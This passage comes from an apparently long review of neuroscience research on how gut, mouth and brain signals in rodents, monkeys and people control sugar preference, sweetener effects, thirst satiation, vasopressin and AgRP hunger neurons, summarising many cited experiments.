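| Drug activates brainstem cells (Tan and colleagues) | Less sweet flavour | 18% (same mice before) | 61% |
| Same drug, mice without the drug's receptor (Tan and colleagues) | Less sweet flavour | 19% (same mice before) | 21% |
| Light silences neuropod cells (Buchanan and colleagues) | Sucrose over sucralose | 91% (unaltered littermates) | 59% |
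| Drugs block glutamate receptors in the duodenum (Buchanan and colleagues) | Sucrose over sucralose | 82% (inactive infusion) | 44% |

The groups were small (four mice in the glutamate experiment), but the changes were large. Silencing the cells did not change how much the mice drank in total, and their preference for sucrose returned when the light was off. It is odd that these mice lost their preference within an hour, when Sclafani's rats kept a learned preference for days without infusions. Perhaps this is because Sclafani's flavours were easy to tell apart, whereas sucrose and sucralose both taste sweet, so the mice may have needed the gut's signal to distinguish them.

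Neuropod cells also release CCK, the hormone that ended sham meals in Smith and Gibbs's rats. Silencing these cells removed the appetite-reducing effect of fat delivered to the stomach, as expected if CCK causes it. But blocking CCK receptors did not change the preference for sucrose. The same type of cell therefore helps to end a meal through CCK and makes sugar attractive through glutamate.

The evidence for the vagus nerve's role is mixed. Berthoud and colleagues cite several studies in which animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after the nerve was cut below the diaphragm. They suggest that such broad surgery may spare some important fibres, or that the remaining system adapts in the following weeks. Activity in the nerve does not fully predict learning either. Galactose, another sugar, activates it about as strongly as glucose but is much less effective at producing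 a learned preference.

Later work has found a separate pathway for fat. In *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, mice that lacked SGLT1 lost all vagal responses to sugar in the intestine but kept their responses to fat. *Rethinking Appetite*, an article in the newsletter ansyme, describes experiments in which researchers destroyed the vagal neurons that respond to one of the two nutrients. The mice no longer learned to like flavours paired with that nutrient but learned normally about the other. When the same group offered solutions with equal calories, mice ate nearly twice as much of a fat and sugar mixture as of either alone. This is hard to explain if the gut signals only energy. The sugar signal also reaches beyond the brainstem. Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025) found in *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication* that glucose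 in the intestine of mice activates the frontal cortex through SGLT1, the vagus nerve and dopamine.

### Feeding people by tube and by mouth

Jacob Helm's patient kept hunger away without tasting her food. Researchers can test this in healthy volunteers by feeding them through a thin tube in the nose. In *Effects of Oral Exposure Duration and Gastric Energy Content on Appetite Ratings* (Wijlens, de Graaf and colleagues, 2016), 37 lean men chewed sponge cake and spat it out for either one or eight minutes while a tube delivered half a litre of blended cake and water, containing either 100 or 700 kilocalories, into their stomachs. Half an hour after the start, the men ate as much as they liked from a lunch of bread rolls.

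The men ate 35% fewer calories at lunch after the 700-kilocalorie load than after the 100-kilocalorie load, even though both loads had the same volume. Chewing for longer made them feel fuller but had no clear effect on how much they ate. In an earlier experiment by the same group, where the loads differed in volume but not energy, men who chewed for eight minutes ate about 17% less afterwards. Wijlens and colleagues think the large difference in energy in the later study may have hidden a smaller effect of chewing.

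Food that bypasses the mouth seems to satisfy people less. Wijlens and colleagues cite work by Cecil in which people became full sooner when they ate soup than when the same soup went straight into the stomach. They also cite a study of chocolate custard in which insulin and the gut hormone GLP-1 rose later and higher after tube feeding than after normal eating. This fits the idea that taste prepares the body for nutrients.

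Spetter, de Graaf and colleagues (2014), in *The Sum of Its Parts*, scanned the brains of 14 men who received half a litre of chocolate milk by mouth, the same amount by tube, or water by tube. While the stomach was filling through the tube, brain activity did not differ between milk and water, so at that stage it probably reflected the stretching of the stomach. In the following 20 minutes, the amygdala, thalamus and putamen, which help process taste and reward, responded more to milk the men had drunk than to milk from the tube. The scans could not capture the drinking itself, because swallowing moves the head. The study also did not measure how much the men would have eaten next, so it shows that taking in a meal by mouth changes the brain's response to it, but not that this change makes people eat less.

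### Why animals drink saccharin

Saccharin and other sweeteners act on the same tongue receptors as sugar. Mice still preferred acesulfame K to water after Tan and colleagues blocked their gut signal, so this preference does not depend on that signal. Drinking saccharin is a clear case of proxy exploitation.

Whether the attraction fades seems to depend on the alternative. Mice that can also drink sugar largely abandon the sweetener within two days, but rats keep drinking it when the alternative is water. *Does low-energy sweetener consumption affect energy intake and body weight?*, a systematic review, covers 16 studies in which rats could drink a saccharin solution or water for two to three weeks. The rats took in about 30 milligrams of saccharin a day, equivalent, according to the review, to 40 times the acceptable daily intake for a person. They evidently still found it attractive, although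 an average over several weeks could hide some decline.

### Do sweeteners weaken the link between taste and energy?

If animals learn how filling a sweet food is from its after-effects, sweetness without energy might weaken that learning for sweet foods in general. Swithers and Davidson tested this idea in *A Role for Sweet Taste* (2008). Sweetness normally predicts energy and triggers early responses such as heat production. They proposed that frequent sweetness without energy would weaken these responses and lead the animal to overeat, burn less energy, or both.

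In the first experiment, rats received yoghurt for five weeks, along with unlimited chow. One group had plain yoghurt on three days a week and glucose-sweetened yoghurt on three others, so sweetness predicted extra calories. A second group followed the same schedule with saccharin instead of glucose. A third had only the glucose yoghurt, on three days a week, which matched the calories the saccharin group got from yoghurt. The saccharin rats gained more weight than either other group and ended with more body fat. But the groups were small (eight to ten rats), and total energy intake over the five weeks did not differ significantly, averaging 3,986 kilocalories for the saccharin rats and 3,837 and 3,809 for the others.

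The second experiment tested the proposed mechanism more directly. After two weeks on the yoghurts, rats ate a small, sweet chocolate snack before their chow. The glucose group then ate less chow than on a day without the snack, but the saccharin group did not. In a third experiment, the saccharin group also had a smaller rise in body temperature after a sweet meal than the glucose group, which suggests that they burned less energy.

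None of the groups in the weight experiment ate only plain yoghurt, so the results could not show whether saccharin had increased weight gain or the pattern of glucose had reduced it. Boakes, Kendig and colleagues (2016), in *Sweetening yoghurt with glucose, but not with saccharin, promotes weight gain*, added a plain-yoghurt group in one of two experiments modelled on the original. The saccharin rats gained no more weight or fat than those on plain yoghurt, and the glucose rats were the heaviest and fattest. In the other experiment, glucose again increased fat, but it did not increase weight gain.

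Boakes and colleagues also found that rats that accepted saccharin more readily gained more weight. Swithers and Davidson had excluded rats that ate less than 70% of their yoghurt, which could have left a saccharin group already prone to gain weight. In their second experiment, however, they excluded similar numbers from the two groups (three of 12 on saccharin and two of 13 on glucose).

Other experiments have supported the original result. In Aoyama and Nagano (2020), *Effects of Saccharin Consumption on Operant Responding for Sugar Reward*, rats given saccharin yoghurt alternated with plain yoghurt ate more chow and gained more weight over three weeks than rats given only plain yoghurt. In *Long-term intake of saccharin decreases post-absortive energy expenditure at rest*, rats gained 146 grams over 17 weeks on saccharin yoghurt and 106 grams on sucrose yoghurt, but the difference became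 significant only in week 16.

The systematic review suggests that the sweetener's effect on weight depends on how rats receive it. The 16 studies that offered saccharin in a separate drink found no significant effect on weight. When researchers mixed it into wet chow at a moderate strength, rats ate more and gained weight faster than rats on unsweetened chow in four of five studies, much as they did when researchers added sucrose or fat. Rats may eat more sweetened chow because it tastes better, but that cannot explain why Aoyama and Nagano's rats ate more of their ordinary, unsweetened chow. So rats sometimes gain weight on saccharin, but it is still unclear whether a weakened link between taste and energy is the cause.

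The evidence in people is more indirect. Lasschuijt, de Graaf and Mars (2021), in *Effects of Oro-Sensory Exposure on Satiation and Underlying Neurophysiological Mechanisms*, describe an experiment in which volunteers drank less orangeade in small sips than in large ones, presumably because small sips keep each gram in the mouth longer. The effect was significant when the orangeade contained sugar but not when it contained a calorie-free sweetener, so the taste may have restrained drinking only when energy came with it. In *Oral Erythritol Reduces Energy Intake during a Subsequent ad libitum Test Meal*, a crossover trial, people ate less after erythritol, a sweetener with almost no usable energy, than after sucralose. These experiments measured what people consumed at one sitting and cannot show whether months of sweetener use would change how well people regulate their eating.

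It is also unclear whether the mouse's gut sensor works the same way in people. Buchanan and colleagues found that tissue grown from one human donor's duodenum released glutamate in response to sucrose but not sucralose, as mouse tissue did. But the review *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that the mouse findings do not establish that these mechanisms determine what children choose to eat.

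### How much of taste is innate

According to Berthoud and colleagues, rodents and humans are born with a few basic biases, such as liking sweet and avoiding bitter, but otherwise know little about what to eat. Signals from the gut can override these biases. Rats learn to seek out a bitter or sour taste when nutrients follow it, and mice learn to choose a less sweet drink over a sweeter one.

The absence of a signal from the gut has a weaker effect. Rats still drink saccharin after weeks of getting no energy from it, and sham-fed rats still gulp sugar solution after many tests. Animals quickly learn to avoid a flavour that has made them ill, even a sweet one, but a sweet taste that has no consequences, good or bad, keeps most of its inborn appeal.

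## Thirst that stops before the water is absorbed

Researchers can tell whether an animal has recovered from a water shortage by measuring how concentrated its blood is. Energy stores have no such simple test. With thirst, researchers can therefore compare when an animal stops drinking with when its body recovers, which is usually at least several minutes later.

### What thirst responds to

Thirst has two main causes. When an animal goes without water or eats a lot of salt, its blood becomes more concentrated and draws water out of the cells. When it sweats heavily or bleeds, it loses water and salt together, so its blood volume falls even if the concentration changes little. *Neurochemical Aspects of the Role of Thirst in Body Fluid Homeostasis* (Szczepanska-Sadowska, 2025) reports that the first kind of thirst creates a need for pure water, while the second also brings an appetite for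 salts. Normally, drinking keeps the blood's osmolality, its concentration of dissolved particles, within 1 to 2%.

Wood, Rolls and Rolls (1982), in *Physiological mechanisms for thirst in the nonhuman primate*, infused salt solution into the veins of three rhesus monkeys, which began to drink once osmolality had risen by 2.3%. Sucrose also made them drink. Urea raised osmolality too, but it enters cells and so does not draw water out of them, and the monkeys did not drink. The sensor therefore seems to respond to cells losing water rather than to concentration itself.

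A day without water raised the monkeys' osmolality by 5.8% and reduced their blood plasma volume by about as much. The researchers then corrected one change at a time intravenously before offering water. Restoring osmolality cut drinking by 85%, but restoring volume cut it by only 3.2%. In earlier experiments, restoring volume had a larger effect in other species, cutting drinking by 20% in rats and 27% in dogs.

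The sensors for osmolality are in the lamina terminalis, a thin structure at the front of the brain. Two of its parts, the subfornical organ (SFO) and the OVLT, lack the normal blood-brain barrier, so their neurons are exposed to the blood's contents. A third part, the median preoptic nucleus, combines their signals. In the thesis *Neural architecture underlying thirst regulation*, which includes work published in 2018, Augustine (2019) found that destroying the excitatory neurons of the median preoptic nucleus greatly reduced how much mice drank when their SFO neurons were stimulated. Stimulating the median preoptic neurons still made mice drink after the SFO neurons had been destroyed.

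Dehydrated people drink their fill in 3 to 10 minutes, but their blood may need 15 to 50 minutes to return to normal (Armstrong and Kavouras, 2019, *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms*). Rolls, Wood and colleagues (1980, *Thirst following water deprivation in humans*) gave water to people who had gone without it for 24 hours. The participants drank 65% of their total in the first two and a half minutes, then slowed sharply before their blood had become significantly more dilute. They said they slowed down because their stomachs felt full.

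### Sham drinking

The fistulas that drain food work equally well for water. In 1939 the physiologist Edward Adolph measured how closely dogs match their drinking to the water they have lost, and R. T. Bellows studied the timing of their drinking. Dogs normally replace a deficit accurately as soon as they reach water. But according to *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation* (Ryan, 2018), animals with an open fistula in the gullet or stomach drink considerably more than they need, and many keep drinking until they look tired.

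In 1949, Towbin tested dogs with opened gullets to find out how much the stomach contributes to stopping thirst. Experiments of this kind showed that filling the stomach reduces drinking even with air, salt water or an inflated balloon, none of which relieves a water shortage. Stomach stretch is therefore another proxy signal for water.

*Drinking in rhesus monkeys* (Wood, Maddison and colleagues, 1980) reports that monkeys deprived of water for 24 hours slowed their drinking after 2 to 4 minutes, before their blood had changed. By the time they stopped, at about 10 minutes, their blood was significantly more dilute, so absorbed water may help to end a drink in this species. Running water into the intestines of monkeys that were sham drinking with an open stomach tube slowed their drinking but did not stop it. Isotonic saline, which is as concentrated as blood, had no such effect.

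The intestinal water had also diluted the blood, and that alone might have explained the reduced drinking. To check, the researchers ran water straight into a vein. This diluted the blood faster and further, yet it reduced sham drinking only about as much as the intestinal water had. If only dilution mattered, water given by vein should have reduced drinking more. Wood's group concluded that something in the intestine, or in the blood vessels leading from it to the liver, also responds to water.

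### Recording thirst neurons while a mouse drinks

Sham drinking shows which signals matter but not when each one reaches the brain. Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016) measured the timing directly in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*. They altered SFO neurons in mice to glow more brightly when active and recorded the light through an optical fibre. The neurons became more active after a night without water, as expected of cells that respond to changes in the blood.

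When the mice drank, the neurons' activity began to fall at the first lick and had fallen substantially within a minute. It levelled off whenever a mouse paused, and the mice stopped drinking when the activity returned to baseline. Blood osmolality and volume had not changed five minutes after the mice began drinking. In a form of sensor tampering, the researchers also used light to silence the neurons in dehydrated mice, which then did not drink. After the light went off, the mice began to drink heavily within about two minutes on average.

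The group then tested which part of drinking causes the fall. Seeing water was not enough, although in the hunger system the sight of food quietens AgRP neurons. Several hundred licks at an empty bottle were not enough either. But touching the inside of the mouth with cold, dry metal did reduce the neurons' activity, and cold water reduced it more per lick than warm water. This may explain why sucking ice relieves thirst and why thirsty rodents will lick cold metal. These rodents are exploiting a proxy, because coolness in the mouth usually accompanies water, but the metal provides none.

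Eating had the opposite effect. SFO neurons became more active as soon as fasted mice began a meal and plateaued within 15 minutes, before the food had raised osmolality. Animals therefore become thirsty at meals before the food causes a water shortage.

### Swallowing salt water

Drinking strong salt water makes dehydration worse, so it would be harmful if thirst stopped whenever liquid passed through the mouth. In the 2016 experiments, drinking concentrated saline at first reduced the neurons' activity just as water did, but the activity rose again after about a minute.

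Zimmerman, Huey and colleagues (2019) traced the reversal to the gut by infusing fluids directly into the stomachs of mice (*A gut-to-brain signal of fluid osmolarity controls thirst satiation*). Water reduced SFO activity after an average of 105 seconds, and concentrated saline increased it. The size of the change increased linearly with the concentration of the fluid, and the response was complete before the blood had measurably changed. Concentrated solutions of substances the gut cannot absorb also excited the neurons, further evidence that sensing happens before absorption.

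Dehydrated mice that received water this way did not drink when offered more, although none had passed through their mouths. When the researchers used light to keep the SFO neurons active during and after the infusion, the mice drank as if they had received no water. In another test, the researchers put salt into the stomach before letting the mice drink pure water. The neurons' activity fell while the mice drank and rose again when they paused, as it does when mice drink salt water. Injecting the same dose of salt into the body did not have this effect.

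| Where the signal arises | What it depends on | When it acts | Effect of concentrated salt water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth and throat | Passage of liquid | From the first lick (mice) | Reduces thirst, as water does |
| Gut | Concentration of the liquid | About 1 to 2 minutes (mice) | Reverses the early fall in thirst |
| Blood | Osmolality of the whole body | From 10 to 15 minutes (mice); 15 to 50 minutes for full recovery (people) | Raises osmolality and keeps the animal thirsty |

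People respond similarly. In a study Ryan describes, gargling with water eased dehydrated volunteers' thirst for about 15 minutes. Strong saline also eased thirst, but the relief wore off within an hour.

The gut's signal travels at least partly through the vagus nerve. Cutting the nerve below the diaphragm greatly weakened the neurons' response to fluid in the stomach and made the infused water less effective at stopping the mice from drinking. Caltech's *How Gut Neurons Communicate with the Brain to Control Thirst* describes related work on vagal neurons, but notes that SFO thirst neurons have no direct connection to neurons in the gut. The route between them is still unknown.

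The role of stomach stretch is less clear. Towbin's dogs and the volunteers with full stomachs suggest that stretch matters, but in Zimmerman's mice the concentration of the fluid determined the response. Saline stretches the stomach as much as water does, yet it made thirst neurons more active. Mice may depend less on stretch than dogs and people do, or stretch may slow drinking without acting through these neurons.

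### A separate pathway for gulping

Augustine looked for the source of the fast signal and found inhibitory neurons in the median preoptic nucleus that connect directly to the SFO's thirst neurons. They became active when mice drank and returned to normal when the mice stopped. Water, isotonic saline and silicone oil all activated them, so the content of the liquid hardly mattered. An empty spout, peanut butter, dry food and a gel that was 98% water did not, although thirsty mice took in about as much water from the gel as from a bowl.

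The neurons appear to respond to how fast the mice drink. Thirty seconds of continuous drinking activated them much more than fifteen two-second drinks, regardless of how much the mice drank. Augustine proposes that the neurons work as a flow meter for gulping. Mice eat gel slowly, so the neurons barely respond to it.

Silencing these neurons had little effect on how much water thirsty mice drank in half an hour, presumably because the gut's response to water still stopped them. Isotonic saline, which is no more dilute than blood, did not trigger that response, and the mice drank much more of it than usual. Mice that were not thirsty did not drink more, so silencing the neurons removed a limit on drinking but did not create thirst.

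The flow-meter cells may respond less uniformly than this account suggests. Augustine recorded the combined light from many cells. When Zimmerman's group imaged individual cells of the same type in 2019, drinking activated 28% and inhibited 36%, a mixture that a combined recording can hide. Augustine also found inhibitory cells in the SFO itself that respond to dilute fluid in the gut, whether or not the mouse has drunk it. Matsuda, Hiyama and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct CCK-positive SFO neurons are involved in persistent or transient suppression*, found separate SFO neurons for lasting and brief reductions in drinking. These neurons produce CCK, which is also the gut hormone that ended sham meals in rats.

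### Animals learn what a drink will do

In the 2019 account, the mouth's effect on thirst is brief unless dilute fluid in the gut sustains it. But Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, found that sham drinking inhibited thirst neurons in proportion to the amount drunk, and that the neurons stayed inhibited for tens of minutes after drinking stopped, although the animals absorbed no water. Both results could hold if salt in the gut actively cancels the early relief, since in sham drinking nothing reaches the gut to cancel it.

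The effect weakened when the animals sham drank repeatedly. Experiments with concentrated saline showed that learning could strengthen or weaken it. *The Neural Basis of Pre-gastric Satiation*, a UCSF dissertation on sham ingestion in rats, reports the same weakening when water in the mouth repeatedly fails to rehydrate the animal. Rats similarly lose conditioned satiety when they sham feed on sugar. This loss might help explain why older experiments disagree about whether sham drinking satisfies an animal for a while or hardly at all, because an animal with long practice would have lost much of the learned effect.

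### Vasopressin falls in advance

The body also controls how much water it loses. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the brain releases vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. In 1980 researchers found that drinking lowers vasopressin in the blood of dehydrated dogs before the blood's concentration changes, and others later found the same in people, monkeys, sheep and rats.

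Kim, Madara and colleagues (2021), in *Neural basis for regulation of vasopressin secretion by anticipated disturbances in osmolality*, recorded the neurons that release vasopressin in thirsty mice. The neurons' activity fell as soon as a water bowl appeared, before the mouse drank. The mice learned this response gradually during training. Activity also fell during drinking, although osmolality does not start to drop until 10 to 15 minutes after a mouse begins to drink. Eating raised the neurons' activity early, through a different brain circuit.

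When Kim and colleagues inhibited the median preoptic nucleus and OVLT together, vasopressin neuron activity no longer fell at the sight of the bowl and fell less during drinking. Inhibiting the SFO made no significant difference. The same experiments found that the sight of water suppresses excitatory neurons in the lamina terminalis. Yang, Wang and Oka (2021), in *Predicting changes in osmolality*, point out that if those neurons also drive thirst, it is unclear why the mouse still wants to drink. Different neurons may control thirst and vasopressin.

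Lowering vasopressin early lets the kidneys start excreting water that the body will soon be able to spare. But the sight of a bowl is a weaker proxy than water in the mouth. A mouse that sees water it cannot reach would presumably start excreting water while it is still dehydrated.

### Why not wait for the blood?

Blood osmolality is the most accurate of these signals, but an animal that kept drinking until osmolality recovered would drink far too much. If the volunteers in the study by Rolls and colleagues had kept drinking at their early pace for 15 minutes, the shortest recovery time that Armstrong and Kavouras give, they would have drunk almost four times as much as they did. Excess water dilutes the blood, which can be fatal in extreme cases.

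Stopping too early is also easier to correct than drinking too much. An animal that stops too early can drink again a few minutes later, and a deficit that took a day to build up will hardly grow in that time, but after drinking too much it has to wait for its kidneys to remove the excess. When the quick signal is wrong, it usually makes the animal stop too early, and if the animal drank salt water, the gut starts to correct the mistake within a minute or two.

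Fast relief may also help animals learn which actions relieve thirst, because relief that comes 15 minutes after a drink is hard to connect with the drink. UCSF (2019) describes the early relief as a reward for drinking. Augustine's dopamine measurements complicate this idea, because drinking by mouth released dopamine, but neither a change in the gut's osmolality nor artificial activation of thirst-quenching neurons did. If dopamine is a fair measure of reward, water in the mouth is rewarding for some reason beyond the fall in thirst. Rewards can take other forms in the brain, so this does not rule out relief as a reward.

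## Hunger neurons that fall silent at the sight and taste of food

Thirst neurons begin to quieten when a mouse takes its first lick of water. The brain's best-known hunger neurons quieten even earlier, when the mouse sees or smells food. These are AgRP neurons, named after agouti-related peptide, a chemical messenger they release. They lie in the arcuate nucleus, at the base of the hypothalamus, and become more active when an animal goes without food. Activating them artificially makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously, and mice that lose them stop eating.

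Until 2015 most researchers thought AgRP neurons sensed hormones and nutrients in the blood. These change slowly, so the neurons should have stayed active until the body began to absorb a meal, and hunger should have faded as their activity fell.

### Recording and stimulating neurons with light

That view came largely from brain slices and from stains that mark recently active cells, neither of which can follow neurons from second to second in a living animal. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, tracked the neurons in living mice with fibre photometry, which Zimmerman's group later used on thirst neurons. Chen's group injected mice with a virus carrying the gene for a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises inside a cell, as it does when a neuron fires. They had bred the mice so that only AgRP neurons would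 make the protein. An optical fibre above the neurons delivered light to excite the protein and carried its glow back to a detector.

Optogenetics uses light to control neurons instead. Researchers give the neurons the gene for channelrhodopsin, a protein that lets current into a cell when light strikes it, so flashes through the fibre make them fire. The mouse then acts as if it were hungry, however much energy it has stored, which makes this a form of sensor tampering.

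### Quiet before the first bite

Chen and colleagues first injected mice with ghrelin, a hormone that rises in hunger, and within five minutes the AgRP neurons glowed 71% brighter. When they put a pellet of chow in the cage, the glow began to fall immediately and reached its new level within seconds. They had expected it to fall gradually as the mouse ate.

In mice that had fasted overnight, chow reduced the signal by 37%, but a rubber stopper of similar size did not reduce it. The researchers timed the first bite from video and found that 96% of the fall had happened by then.

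Two other groups found the same response that year. Betley and colleagues described it in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015). Mandelblat-Cerf and colleagues, in *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, recorded the neurons' electrical impulses directly and saw firing drop in food-restricted mice, so the fall is unlikely to be an artefact of the glowing protein.

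The response depended on the food, the mouse's hunger and whether the mouse could reach the food. Peanut butter reduced the signal by 54% in fasted mice and by 24% in fed mice, which hardly responded to chow. When the peanut butter was visible but out of reach, the signal fell somewhat less. When it was under the cage, where the mice could only smell it, the signal fell by 12% and recovered within eight minutes. Removing chow after two minutes also brought the signal back, though much more slowly than it had fallen.

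These results suggest that the fall reflects the calories a mouse expects to eat. But peanut butter is both tastier and richer than chow, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of taste and calories. In *Dynamics of Gut-Brain Communication Underlying Hunger* (Beutler, Chen and colleagues, 2017), mice with a larger fall ate more chow over the next 20 minutes, and the size of the fall accounted for about a third of the variation in intake. A bacterial toxin that makes mice feel ill shrank the fall from 35% to 13% and cut intake from 0.57 to 0.10 grams.

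### Nutrients have to follow

The fall does not last unless the mouse eats. Beutler and colleagues showed fasted mice caged chocolate that they could not reach. The AgRP signal was down by 20% after five minutes but by only 7% after 20 minutes, although the chocolate was still there. When the mice ate chocolate, the signal fell by 29% and stayed low even after the researchers took the rest away.

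To find out which part of eating keeps the neurons' activity low, they infused glucose, fat and protein solutions of equal volume and calories straight into the stomach.

| Infusion into a fasted mouse's stomach | Change in AgRP signal at the end |
|---|---|
| Water | −2.2% |
| Sucralose | −2.1% |
| Protein fragments | −16.8% |
| Fat | −25.7% |
| Glucose | −26.5% |

More concentrated solutions of each nutrient produced larger falls in hunger neuron activity. Fructose and galactose worked about as well as glucose, whereas the gut signal that leads mice to prefer sugar barely responds to fructose. The gut therefore seems to influence appetite through at least two energy signals, one that makes a sugar attractive and another that quietens hunger neurons.

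The second signal does not depend on glucose reaching the blood. Injecting glucose into the abdomen kept blood glucose high for at least half an hour but quietened the neurons only briefly. Several gut hormones, including CCK, also quieten them, as do drugs that imitate such hormones, according to *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake*.

Su, Alhadeff and Betley (2017), in *Nutritive, Post-Ingestive Signals Are the Primary Regulators of AgRP Neuron Activity*, showed how mice learn what to expect from a food. Neuroscience News' *Shutting Off Hunger's Alarm System* describes the experiment. Hungry mice received an unfamiliar, calorie-free strawberry gel. Seeing and smelling it had no effect on their AgRP neurons. Eating it reduced the neurons' activity for about 200 seconds, and this effect shrank with repetition. The same mice then ate a strawberry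 gel that contained calories. This time activity stayed low after they ate, and when they next encountered the caloric gel, activity fell before they ate.

Other mice had the caloric gel first. When they later met the calorie-free version, their neurons quietened in advance, but feedback from the gut made them active again after about 200 seconds. One meal had been enough for the mice to learn to expect calories. Rats that sham feed, by contrast, need several tests to lose their conditioned satiety. The neurons may respond to a missing nutrient long before the animal changes how much it eats.

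The gel result seems to conflict with the 2015 finding that chocolate quietened these neurons in mice that had never tasted it. But those mice had already eaten peanut butter, and chocolate may have smelled similar to them. Their response also became faster over four tests, so learning played some part.

### A further dip with every bout of licking

AgRP neuron activity falls so much at the start of a meal that it was hard to see what the neurons do while a mouse is eating, and the 2015 recordings showed little change during each bout. Aitken, Ly and colleagues (2023), in *Negative feedback control of hunger circuits by the taste of food*, repeated the recordings with a protein that responds better to changes at low firing rates. They gave fasted mice a bottle of Ensure, a liquid meal of sugar, fat and protein, and measured the signal in units of its typical fluctuation before the bottle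 appeared.

When the bottle appeared, the signal fell by 6.0 units and stayed low. Each bout of licking lowered it by about another 2.5 units. This dip began with the first lick, was deepest around the last, and faded over the next ten seconds or so. The dips were about as large in fed mice as in fasted ones and did not weaken during the session.

The researchers then varied what was in the bottle. Licking an empty bottle had no effect, and water slightly increased activity. Glucose and pure fat caused dips, as did sucralose and silicone oil, which feels like fat in the mouth but has no calories. Blocking the CCK receptor that carries the gut's signal about fat did not change the dips. The dips also begin too soon after the first lick to come from the gut, so they must depend on the taste and texture of food.

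Calories did affect the level from which the dips started. Over ten minutes of drinking, the signal averaged 5.2 units below baseline with sucrose, 3.7 with MDG and 2.3 with sucralose. MDG, the modified glucose, activates the gut's sugar sensor but has no usable energy, so sweetness and the gut's sugar sensor together quieten the hunger neurons more than sweetness alone does.

To find out whether the dips matter, Aitken and colleagues counteracted them with a laser that stimulated the AgRP neurons only while the mouse was licking. The laser flashed just five times a second, because these neurons fire 20 to 30 times a second in a fasted mouse and the researchers didn't want to make the mouse as hungry as a fast would.

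With the light, the average number of licking bouts rose from 17 to 26.7, while the length of each bout hardly changed. Most of the extra bouts came in the second half of the session, when the count was 3.0 without the light and 9.9 with it. In the first half, it was 14 without the light and 16.8 with it, which is not a reliable difference. The light had little effect while the mice were eating eagerly, but it delayed their loss of interest.

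The timing of the flashes was essential. When the mice received the same number at random moments, they licked no more than usual. The stimulation does not seem to have made the drink taste better, because the mice did not come to prefer a flavour that they had drunk with the light on.

The signal probably reaches AgRP neurons from the dorsomedial hypothalamus, a neighbouring region whose neurons inhibit them. About 44% of the cells that Aitken and colleagues imaged there became active when mice licked Ensure. Most cells that responded to sucrose also responded to sucralose, but over a 30-minute session only the response to licking sucrose grew. Meanwhile the mice drank less and less sucrose and more and more sucralose. Nutrients in the gut seem to strengthen these cells' response to taste, which would help a sweet taste end a meal that contains energy.

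This may partly explain why sham-feeding rats keep drinking. If rats respond as mice do, a rat sham feeding on sugar solution gets the dips in AgRP activity but not the gut signal that would keep that activity low and amplify the effect of each lick. The dips alone are then too weak to stop it drinking. Satiation neurons in the brainstem, which also help to end a normal meal, would lack most of their usual input from the gut too.

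### How neurons that are quiet during a meal can make an animal eat

AgRP neurons make a mouse eat when researchers stimulate them, yet they are normally mostly quiet by the time it starts eating. Zachary Knight, who led the 2015 work by Chen and colleagues, proposed that their main job is to make an animal look for food. UCSF (2015) quotes him as saying that drugs aimed at these neurons might change "the decision to go to the grocery store" and not necessarily the decision to take another bite. If so, the fall in activity would end the search once the animal found food.

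This does not explain why stimulated mice eat so much of the food in front of them. One possibility is that a minority of AgRP neurons stays active during meals but goes undetected because photometry adds up the light from many cells. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely to be the main explanation, because the AgRP fibres that run to the paraventricular hypothalamus, and strongly promote eating there, also went quiet when food appeared.

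Another possibility is that the neurons' effect outlasts their activity. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, tested this by using light to stimulate the AgRP neurons of fed mice for an hour with no food in the cage, then turning off the light and offering food. The mice ate almost as much as they would have after an overnight fast. One minute of stimulation raised intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and the effect levelled off at about 30 minutes of stimulation. Waiting half an hour between the stimulation and the food reduced the effect only modestly.

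Thirst neurons do not work this way. Stimulating them for an hour before water was available did not change how much mice drank, but stimulating them while mice could drink made the mice lick about 500 times, compared with three times without stimulation. Drinking therefore seems to require thirst neurons to be active at the time, which fits the finding that mice stop drinking when those neurons return to baseline.

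Chen, Essner and colleagues (2019), in *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, traced the lasting effect to neuropeptide Y. AgRP neurons release three messengers that affect eating: the AgRP peptide, GABA (the brain's main inhibitory transmitter) and neuropeptide Y. When the researchers disabled these one at a time, mice without working AgRP or GABA signalling still ate after earlier stimulation, but mice without neuropeptide Y did not. Restoring neuropeptide Y in the AgRP neurons alone brought the effect back.

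In a further test, the light went on and off every two minutes while food was available. Normal mice ate equally whether it was on or off, but mice without neuropeptide Y ate while it was on and stopped within seconds when it went off. From their data on normal mice, Chen and colleagues estimated that the lasting hunger builds up with a time constant of about 4 minutes and decays with one of about 47 minutes, long enough to last through a meal.

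But neuropeptide Y cannot be essential to ordinary hunger, because earlier studies found that mice born without it eat nearly normally. Their brains may compensate during development, or other signals may sustain a meal when AgRP neurons are not artificially stimulated. The light also makes the cells fire together, which they would not do naturally.

A third explanation is that animals learn to eat to relieve hunger. Mice avoid having their AgRP neurons stimulated, and Betley's group also found that they came to prefer flavours and places they had experienced while the neurons were inhibited. If AgRP activity is unpleasant, finding food brings relief. Hunger returns if the animal doesn't eat the food, so in time it could learn that eating makes the relief last. On this account, the neurons promote eating through learning and do not need to be active while the animal eats.

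However, the evidence conflicts on whether AgRP activity is pleasant or unpleasant. In the 2016 experiments, it was positively reinforcing and made mice prefer the foods they ate afterwards. Both findings may be right, since hunger could be unpleasant when there is nothing to eat and still make food more enjoyable once it arrives. The lasting effect and the learned one are also compatible, since neuropeptide Y could sustain the current meal while the animal learns from relief, which affects later meals.

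### Ghrelin and the prediction of a shortage

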